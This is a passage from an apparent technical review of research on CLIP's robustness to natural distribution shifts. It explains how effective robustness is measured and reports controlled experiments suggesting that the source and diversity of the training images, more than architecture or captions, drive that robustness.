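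## Effective robustness and what causes it in image-text models

The cue-conflict images, silhouettes and anagrams described so far are artificial. Ordinary images differ from a network's training photographs in less controlled ways. For example, a chair might be photographed from above, drawn in pencil or left lying on a bed. CLIP became known for its robustness mainly through tests on such images. To explain the results, researchers have trained pairs of models that differ in as few respects as possible, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing existing models.

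### Natural and synthetic shifts

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if a program has modified existing pictures, for example by adding noise or blur, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. A test set of drawings can therefore count as natural, even though drawings aren't photographs.

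Most of the research uses five natural test sets, all built around ImageNet's classes:

| Test set | What changes compared with ImageNet's own test images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Very little: new photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Style: paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style and colour: black-and-white sketches |
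| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint, for 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty: images of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 had misclassified |

ObjectNet comes closest to a test of constancy because it varies the viewpoint, but a model only has to name the object, not report its shape or slant. Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows an unusual pattern because of how the dataset's makers selected the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but for more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Many researchers therefore leave it out of their analyses.

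Robustness to synthetic shifts is a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar distortions, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports a similar split for CLIP, which improved on standard models under natural shifts but generally not in the paper's other robustness tests.

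### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because a model can raise it just by becoming better at recognising images in general. In their example, one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses 5.

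Their solution starts from 78 ordinary ImageNet models, from AlexNet to much newer CNNs. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on ImageNet, using a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $x$ with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and so stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale the models lie close to a straight line. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95). With $w$ and $b$ for the slope and intercept of the line, the expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ of a model with ImageNet accuracy $x$ satisfies

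$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

Effective robustness is the distance between a model's actual accuracy on the shifted images and this expectation:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet models score 12 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models score 6 points lower. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the baseline on ImageNet-V2 is therefore about 63%. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy reaches about 69%, and the 6-point difference is its effective robustness. People do about equally well on the two test sets, so harder images alone don't explain the drop.

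The expected drop shrinks as accuracy rises, so a small drop is not always a sign of effective robustness. Noisy Student, for example, is highly accurate and loses 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points at its accuracy, so its effective robustness is only 1.1 points.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model's shifted accuracy falls. On a test that compares neighbouring frames of the same video, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the shifted accuracy of ResNet-50s by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes.

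Before CLIP, almost nothing produced a sizeable gain on natural shifts. The study included 86 models trained or designed specifically for robustness, and most of their techniques had little or no effect. Training on a larger and more varied dataset was the only approach that helped on several shifts, and it did not always work. A CNN trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, while a ResNet-101 trained on Google's far larger JFT was 0.2 points below it.

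### CLIP's gain and the effect of adapting it to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts: the five test sets above and two made from video frames. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet images of the same classes. Zero-shot CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet's labels, narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The best of them has the same ImageNet accuracy as the ResNet-101, so higher ImageNet accuracy does not explain its advantage on the shifted images.

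The researchers' explanation was that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet. For example, if bananas in ImageNet usually lie on a certain background, a classifier trained on ImageNet can use the background to identify them, whereas zero-shot CLIP is less likely to because it isn't trained on that dataset. They added that CLIP may still exploit patterns that its own training images share with the test images.

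To examine this, the researchers trained a new final classifier on the vectors from CLIP's image network, using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly. The largest loss was 4.7 points, on ImageNet-R, and the losses on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet ranged from 1.9 to 3.8 points. Accuracy improved noticeably only on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, fading gradually as the researchers increased the number of labelled examples per class.

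This procedure leaves the image network unchanged and replaces only the final step that turns its vectors into labels. Much of the measured robustness must therefore depend on how a classifier uses the vectors, as well as on what they contain. A robustness score alone cannot show whether a model has a stable internal representation.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) took CLIP models with five different image networks and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Fine-tuning generally reduced effective robustness, but for almost all the original training sets, the models kept a significant part of it. They also found that in most of the robust zero-shot models, a few entries of the image vector are far larger than the rest. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lacked these outliers, and fine-tuning removed them. The outliers may be a sign of robustness, but they cannot be its whole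 cause, because the fine-tuned models were still partly robust without them.

### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues examined five differences between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier: the number of training images, the contrastive loss, the use of text at test time, the use of text during training, and the source of the images.

The number of images was the easiest factor to rule out. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the full dataset. The models became less accurate but stayed on the same line on ImageNet-V2. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125 did not change effective robustness either. However, these experiments used at most ImageNet's 1.2 million images, and Taori and colleagues note that extra images might start to help only in larger datasets.

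To test whether CLIP's loss explains its effective robustness, Fang and colleagues looked at networks trained on ImageNet images without captions using SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which compare altered versions of images. These networks had little or no effective robustness, so comparing pairs is unlikely to be enough by itself. However, CLIP compares images with text, which none of these methods does.

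Text at test time means the phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", that CLIP compares with an image. The researchers tried more than a hundred variations, including different class names, synonyms and phrases padded with random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Random guessing is equally inaccurate on both test sets, so mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers narrows the gap between its two accuracies while lowering both. Changing the wording improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would.

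#### The same photographs with labels or captions

Testing the effect of text during training requires images that have both labels and captions. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where uploaders had added titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues retrieved this text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. Much of the text describes the picture poorly, such as the title "SILENT ROCKER" for a photograph of a rocking chair. Still, the name of the correct class appears in the text for 94% of the images.

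They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the labels of the same photographs. They also tried replacing the captions with a template such as "a photo of a [class name]".

| Text or labels used in training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Title, description and tags | 31.5% |
| Template followed by title, tags and description | 34.7% |
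| Template only | 50.5% |
| Class labels, ordinary classifier | 48.7% |

The type of supervision greatly affected accuracy, but on most of the shifts the models followed roughly the same line and were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's finished model, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

This is fairly strong evidence that adding captions to ImageNet's photographs does not make a model robust. It is weaker evidence about captions in general, because the model trained on full captions recognised only 9.1% of the objects in ObjectNet and 2.7% of the sketches, which left little room for differences to appear. The captions were also written for friends and other Flickr users, and many would not have helped anyone picture the photograph.

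#### The same web images without a language model

The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on this collection does show robustness, lying above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result from the images with almost no use of language.

They started with a vision transformer trained with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. To teach it ImageNet's classes, they searched YFCC's titles and descriptions for class names and kept the images whose text matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on these 1.69 million images, 11.4% of the collection.

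| Training on YFCC-15M, both with a ViT-B/16 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift and have similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that more diverse training images cause nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They think captions contribute indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes.

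Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters. The claim about diversity goes beyond this evidence, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways and neither experiment varied diversity alone.

### Which training images help

Two later studies looked more closely at the images. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps, collected from Reddit. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million images.

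No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions or Shutterstock did much better than the rest. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. A model can therefore be robust to one kind of change and not to another, depending on where its training images came from. We would not expect this if the model had learned a general ability to ignore irrelevant variation.

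Mixing training sources produced intermediate robustness. A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images fell between the lines for models trained on either source alone. Training on all 30 million images from the two sources raised accuracy but left the model on the same intermediate line. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing their training images. A mixture of two sources is presumably more diverse than either one, so diversity in this loose sense does not guarantee greater robustness.

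In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the training data by adding images in several styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches, to a base set of mostly natural photographs. They kept the total number of training images comparable and tested all the models on classifying the same sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
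|---|---|
| Mostly natural photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no added sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes in the test's list of options | 19.2% |
| Photographs and sketches of classes outside that list | 27.1% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles, but no sketches, to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points. The models evidently learned something from paintings and clip art that carries over to pencil drawings. The model that was also trained on sketches of the tested classes scored another 14 points higher, so the transfer was far from complete. Transfer failed altogether for very simple line drawings, which had too little in common with the other styles.

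Surprisingly, adding sketches did not help at all in the third row. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the only sketches in training show, say, cats and chairs, a model can learn that every sketch shows a cat or a chair. This is true of its training set but not of the test images, so it misclassifies a sketch of a dog. The fourth row supports this explanation, because sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers did help.

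The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the main experiments with two other image networks, both transformers, and with a different contrastive loss. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the training styles became more varied, but CLIP was consistently better, which suggests that learning from text has some effect of its own.

### Evidence that the supervision matters too

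*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) challenges Fang and colleagues most directly. It also compared CLIP with classifiers whose labels came from searching captions for class names. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP on images from LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on images from YFCC. These differences between the two methods suggest that the images alone do not determine robustness.

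Their YFCC result seems to contradict the close match that Fang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the two classifiers learned from different sets of images within the same collection. Fang and colleagues first trained theirs on all 14.8 million images with SimCLR, while a classifier trained only on labels cannot use an image whose caption contains no class name.

Feuer and colleagues' results on filtering are also compatible with the view that the images matter most. A CLIP model trained on two million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and an average of 5.4% under shift. A model trained on 2.2 million images chosen because their captions clearly named a class scored 16.7% and 10.8%. The researchers attribute this improvement to the labelling strategy, but filtering also changes which images the model learns from.

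Feuer and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from weak models. Trends among models with 30% accuracy may not hold at 80%, especially when the loss function differs. They therefore built smaller datasets covering 100 of ImageNet's classes, on which a classifier can reach high accuracy. All the networks in the next table use the ResNet-50 architecture. "Shifted" means the average over ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A.

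| Training images | Classifier: ImageNet | Classifier: shifted | CLIP: ImageNet | CLIP: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 124,000 images | 80.1% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 21.7% |
| The same plus OpenImages, 259,000 | 83.4% | 39.5% | 57.5% | 25.1% |
| The same plus OpenImages and LAION, 713,000 | 83.3% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 29.6% |

OpenImages is another labelled photo collection. Adding LAION images to the classifier's training set raised its accuracy under distribution shift by 15 points while its ImageNet accuracy stayed the same, so nearly all of the gain is effective robustness. This is some of the clearest evidence that training images matter, although the paper reporting it argues for the importance of the loss. Supervision also makes a large difference in the table, where the classifier beats CLIP everywhere, but the two differ so much in ordinary accuracy that it is hard to say how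 much of the difference is robustness.

#### How captions could help in theory

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, used a simplified mathematical model to explain how captions might contribute. Suppose cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The model reduces each picture to two numbers. The first, $a$, describes the animal and averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The second, $g$, describes the ground and is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Cows differ a lot from one another, so $a$ has a large variance $\sigma^2$, while $g$ hardly varies within each type of ground.

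An ordinary classifier tends to rely on the ground because it is the steadier clue. When ground and animal no longer go together in the test images, its accuracy is at most two thirds. After contrastive training with captions that describe each animal in detail, the match between a picture and the word "cow" is approximately

$$s_{\text{cow}} = (1+\sigma^2)\,a + (2p-1)\,g$$

where $p$ is the share of training pictures in which animal and ground go together. The score for "camel" is the same with the sign reversed. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $p$ is close to 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the ground a weight of 1. A typical cow on sand, with $a$ = 1 and $g$ = −1, then scores 2 − 1 = 1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", so the answer is right. Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least 81% in this case, where no method could exceed 85%.

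The extra weight comes entirely from the captions. If every caption is only "cow", the term $\sigma^2$ disappears, both weights are 1, and the cow on sand scores 0. Mentioning the exact shade of the grass makes almost no difference.

Captions can also help by mentioning things that are not the subject of a picture. A classifier that learns from pictures of green trees may treat green as part of being a tree. If the caption of a wolf picture mentions the bare trees in the background, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green, which it would not learn from the label "wolf" alone.

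The paper's small-scale experiments support the theory. In one, nearly all the digits from 0 to 4 had blue backgrounds in training and nearly all the digits from 5 to 9 had red ones. When tested on random backgrounds, contrastive models did better than classifiers, as long as the captions specified the exact digit. Another experiment trained small networks on top of frozen ones, and replacing real captions with class labels reduced robustness to the ImageNet shifts. However, the mathematical model is linear and assumes that the object varies more than its surroundings, which is often untrue of photographs.

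The theory fits the ImageNet-Captions results, because a title like "SILENT ROCKER" contains little of the detail that is supposed to help. It may also explain the small advantage Kempf and colleagues found for CLIP, although their added images had only template captions.

#### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on the same 10 million web images, using the same ViT-B/16 design and training schedule. One learned from images and captions, as in CLIP, and the other from images alone, using DINO. The researchers then fitted a final classifier to each network using ImageNet's labels. The CLIP network scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, while the DINO network scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions helped much more with fine distinctions, raising accuracy at identifying car models from 54.1%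 to 74.7%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the scale of the data and not on language. Their test could hardly have shown anything else, because they fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels, which removed most of CLIP's advantage in Radford and colleagues' experiment. For example, the official CLIP and DINO models were trained on very different collections, yet with fitted classifiers both lose 10.6 points on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 is also the shift on which Nguyen and colleagues found no difference between training sources.

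### Controlling for two training distributions

All these gains are measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, which may be unfair to models trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made a second reference test from YFCC images, which they labelled by searching the captions for class names. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC did better on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet, but at equal accuracy on the YFCC test, the order was mostly reversed. Each group looked robust when the reference test came from the other group's training data.

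The proposed solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. With $x$ for accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ for accuracy on the second test, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x,y)}{1-\beta(x,y)} = w_x \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + w_y \ln\frac{y}{1-y} + b$$

Effective robustness is again the difference between actual and expected accuracy. The next table shows averages over ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and ObjectNet.

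| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only reference | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION images | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.6 points | 1.3 points |

Almost all of the advantage disappears. The new baseline also fits much better. For the comparison between ImageNet and LAION, it explains 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, compared with 22% for the old one. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

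This is consistent with the finding that training data cause CLIP's higher accuracy on shifted images. CLIP models still recognise more of the sketches and paintings, but this no longer seems to be unusually good generalisation beyond their training data. Their accuracy on sketches is about what one would predict from their accuracy on ImageNet and on images like those they learned from.

The result depends heavily on what the second reference test contains. LAION comes from the whole web, so a test set drawn from it probably includes some drawings and paintings. Controlling for accuracy on such a test would partly control for the ability to recognise drawings, which is what ImageNet-Sketch measures. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted images, and they acknowledge that the shifted test sets may be familiar to models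 trained on web data. Their method also needs access to the training distribution, so they could not apply it to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training set is private. Crabbé and colleagues accept the finding but keep ImageNet as the only reference, since that is where the models clearly differ.

### What "data rather than architecture" means here

The claim that CLIP's robustness comes from data rather than architecture is about effective robustness on natural shifts, with ImageNet as the reference. When researchers plot accuracy on a shifted test set against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on images from the same source usually fall along one line even if their architectures differ, but changing the source can move a model to a different line.

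Two kinds of comparison support this. Taori and colleagues held the training images fixed, and their 78 ImageNet models lay close to one line despite very different designs. Nguyen and colleagues held the network fixed, and their six image sources produced different lines on most shifts. Crabbé and colleagues varied both the network and the training data. Across two ResNets and three vision transformers, the CLIP models trained on web collections were robust and the supervised ImageNet models were not. A ResNet-50 CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions was not robust either.

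"Data" in this claim refers to the source and content of the images more than their number. Doubling a training set with images from the same sources raises accuracy but tends to leave effective robustness unchanged. The claim is also compatible with supervision having a smaller effect, as Kempf and colleagues' comparison suggests. The controlled experiments that separate the effects of images and supervision all use far fewer images than CLIP's 400 million, so captions could have a larger effect at that scale.

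Architecture matters more on other tests. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that, among models of similar size with the same kind of pre-training, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets to changes such as JPEG compression. It also found that larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones. The changes it tested are synthetic, so these results do not conflict with the findings on sketches and ObjectNet.

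CLIP with a ResNet-50 is effectively robust on natural shifts, yet it is about as texture-biased as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A model can therefore gain this kind of robustness without coming to prefer shape over texture, so humanlike robustness and humanlike shape bias need separate explanations.

Radford and colleagues did not think CLIP had solved the underlying problem of generalisation. It recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, and a basic statistical classifier working directly on the pixels did better. They searched CLIP's training set and found almost no images resembling these digits. They concluded that training on such a large and varied collection mostly sidesteps the problem by making it likely that any test image will resemble a training image.

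## How far robustness depends on having seen similar images

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a pencil sketch of a dog is unlike nearly everything an ImageNet classifier was trained on. The same sketch may be ordinary for a CLIP model trained on web images, which include many drawings. A high score on the ImageNet-Sketch test therefore shows that the classifier can generalize beyond the kinds of images in its training data, but CLIP may score well because it was trained on similar sketches. To test whether CLIP can also generalize this way, researchers have removed selected images from LAION, a public dataset of web images, and trained CLIP again on the rest.

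Suppose CLIP labels the sketch of the dog correctly. Its training data may have included a near-copy, such as the same drawing slightly cropped, with a caption that mentioned a dog. If not, the data may still have included plenty of other sketches of dogs. If it included none, CLIP must have transferred features learned from photographs of dogs and perhaps from sketches of other things.

### Removing the images closest to the test

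Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors in an existing CLIP model. By this measure, 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate among LAION's 400 million images, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. Even if CLIP recognised those sketches only because of the duplicates, this would account for only about three percentage points of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

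But training images can help without being duplicates of the test images. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had an almost identical counterpart in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest counterpart had a similarity of 0.38. Similar training images may not have caused the difference, because a sketch unlike anything on the web may also be strange or poorly drawn.

The researchers therefore removed images and retrained CLIP. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and then removed every web image $x$ that was more similar to $t$ than that:

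$$s(t,x) > \max_{d\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,d)$$

If the closest match in ImageNet to the dog sketch is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6, for example, every web image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 must be removed. This removes copies of the sketch and probably many other sketches of similar dogs. Afterwards, the web collection is no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

The starting dataset combined the 200 million LAION images that remained after deduplication with ImageNet's training images, which were given simple captions. The researchers trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on each version of this dataset.

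| Test set | Accuracy before removal | Images removed for this test set | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removal for all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 0.38 million | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.7% | 0.27 million | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 8.34 million | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 5.74 million | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 0.27 million | 43.7% | 44.4% |
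| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 0.14 million | 23.0% | 22.2% |

The two sets with drawings and other renditions were the only ones for which LAION had many images to remove. They were also the only ones that lost more than a point in either condition, apart from small drops on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A when the researchers pruned for all six sets.

Near-copies in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. The trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scored about 36 points above that prediction before the most similar images were removed from its training data and about 31 points above it afterwards, so those images account for roughly 15% of its advantage. However, the similarity scores came from a CLIP model, which may have missed some resemblances that matter.

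In a further experiment, the researchers discarded many more training images (50, 100 or 150 million). Accuracy on a test set fell much faster when they started with the images most similar to it than when they discarded images at random. Starting with the least similar images did little harm until about 100 million were left. Accuracy therefore depends on training images that are broadly similar to the test images, though it depends little on the very closest ones.

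### CLIP trained only on photographs

Removing a sketch's closest matches leaves many other sketches in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove drawings altogether in the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They first labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions.

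The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels to sort the rest of the collection. They set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions. They kept 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out the remaining 64% of the collection as ambiguous. With a looser threshold, they estimated that renditions make up about 14% of the LAION sample but only 1% of ImageNet.

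The test sets also needed sorting, because of 1,000 images from a supposed set of paintings, 101 were natural and another 104 were ambiguous. The next table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models with the same architecture and the same number of training images.

| Training images, 57 million in each case | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
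| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The dataset size and the contrastive loss stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Adding more natural images did not make up for missing renditions. With training sets of between 4 and 57 million images, models trained without renditions consistently reached only around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on a random LAION sample of the same size on most rendition test sets.

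The result is also relevant to texture bias because the researchers used texture to separate the two kinds of image. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on images with fine texture did badly on images whose texture was flat or missing. CLIP's ability to recognise objects without their usual texture evidently depends heavily on training images that lack it. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly found that training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias, although the follow-up did not measure shape bias.

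The 17.8% figure may be too high or too low as a measure of transfer from photographs to renditions. Some drawings probably slipped past the classifier, which would inflate the figure. If they made up just 1% of the 57 million images, the model would have seen over half a million of them. But the figure could also be too low, because the cleaned test sets contain the renditions that the classifier was surest about, which are probably the least like photographs. On the original test sets, accuracy on renditions was 22.0% without renditions in training and 40.7% with the random sample. The researchers also did not match the kinds of object in their natural and rendition collections, so some of the gain from adding renditions could come from better coverage of the tested objects.

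### Why the two results are compatible

The first study found that CLIP still does well on sketches when the most similar images are removed from its training data, while the second found that it does badly when renditions are removed. The results differ because the first study had left most of the renditions in. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifier on the first study's pruned dataset, they found that at least 6.4% of the images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. The pruning therefore left well over ten million renditions from which CLIP could learn what drawings look like.

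The second study still challenges the first one's interpretation. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses its large, diverse dataset to learn features that generalise better. The photograph-only models suggest that, for drawings, the features generalise well mainly within styles that the training data cover. But the 2023 study had already raised the possibility that CLIP recognises sketches of dogs by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. This would also be generalisation, though more limited than recognising drawings after seeing only photographs.

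### New styles and new combinations

Kempf and colleagues tested this possibility by controlling which styles and classes appeared together in training. As described in the previous section, adding other styles but no sketches raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. Adding sketches of other classes that the model could choose as answers did not help.

Training on the other styles plus sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers gave 36.9% accuracy, the best result without sketches of the tested classes. A model that also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. The combination therefore recovers 17.4 of the 24.8 points between 19.5% and 44.3%, or 70%. The other 30% seems to require sketches of the tested classes.

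This fits the 2023 pruning result well. Kempf and colleagues argue that the pruned collection resembled their own training set with varied styles and sketches of other objects, so CLIP could combine familiar classes with a familiar style. They add that other factors may have contributed. Some sketches of the tested classes may also have remained after pruning if they were not similar enough to any test image.

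CLIP generalised less well to "quickdraw" images, which are very simple line drawings. It recognised 50.7% of them when it had trained on drawings of the same classes, but just 1.7% when it had seen those classes only in other styles. Although it had learned to recognise simple line drawings, almost none of this ability carried over to classes it had not seen drawn.

One suspected cause was that some captions named the style as well as the object, which might have led CLIP to separate these drawings from other pictures. Removing the style from the captions brought the drawings' vectors closer to those of other images of the same class, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

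The researchers then looked inside the image network and found that quickdraw images shared fewer important neurons with the other styles and produced less similar representations in the intermediate layers. They attribute this to the network having learned a partly separate way of recognising simple drawings. Such a method works for classes that appear in the training drawings, but it does not let the network apply what it learned about other classes from photographs or paintings.

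For clip art and sketches, by contrast, better transfer came with more sharing of features across styles. The researchers measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. When they added varied styles to the training data, the most important features for a class overlapped more across styles, by 7.1 points for clip art and 4.1 points for sketches. These are correlations, but it is plausible that transfer consists of using the same features across styles. The quickdraw result also shows that accuracy on a familiar style is poor evidence of a general ability, since a network can reach 50.7% with features that are almost useless for a new class.

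These experiments used about half a million to ten million training images, far fewer than the largest CLIP models were trained on. Training on larger collections might lead models to share more of what they learn across styles, or it might simply leave fewer combinations of class and style unseen.

### Classes with few training images

Coverage also depends on how often something appears. Web collections contain many pictures of some objects and very few of others, a pattern called a long-tailed distribution. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that a class's frequency in the training data predicted CLIP's accuracy on that class less well than it predicted the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

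Part of the reason is how CLIP is trained. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes at every step, so it keeps learning to favor common classes over rare ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch. In a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions, the captions cover only about 600 classes, so many common classes may be absent when a rare one appears.

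To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to choose from a random subset of the classes at each step. This reduced their bias towards common classes to about the level of a CLIP model trained with template captions. With a subset of about 100 classes, accuracy also improved. More descriptive captions and larger datasets made CLIP's accuracy depend even less on class frequency.

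CLIP still needs some coverage of a class in its training data. When the researchers cut the rare classes in ImageNet-Captions to one image each, or to none, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them. A new model did much better when it used the text network of an already trained CLIP model, kept fixed during training. That network had learned about the missing classes from a far larger collection of image-text pairs, so the new model benefited indirectly from this earlier coverage. CLIP's training method can therefore make better use of a few examples, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can work without them.

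### Backgrounds that usually accompany an object

A model trained on images from the web also learns which things tend to appear together in them. Most photographs of polar bears show snow, for instance, so CLIP may use the snow to recognise the bear. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set built to find such cases. It contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife.

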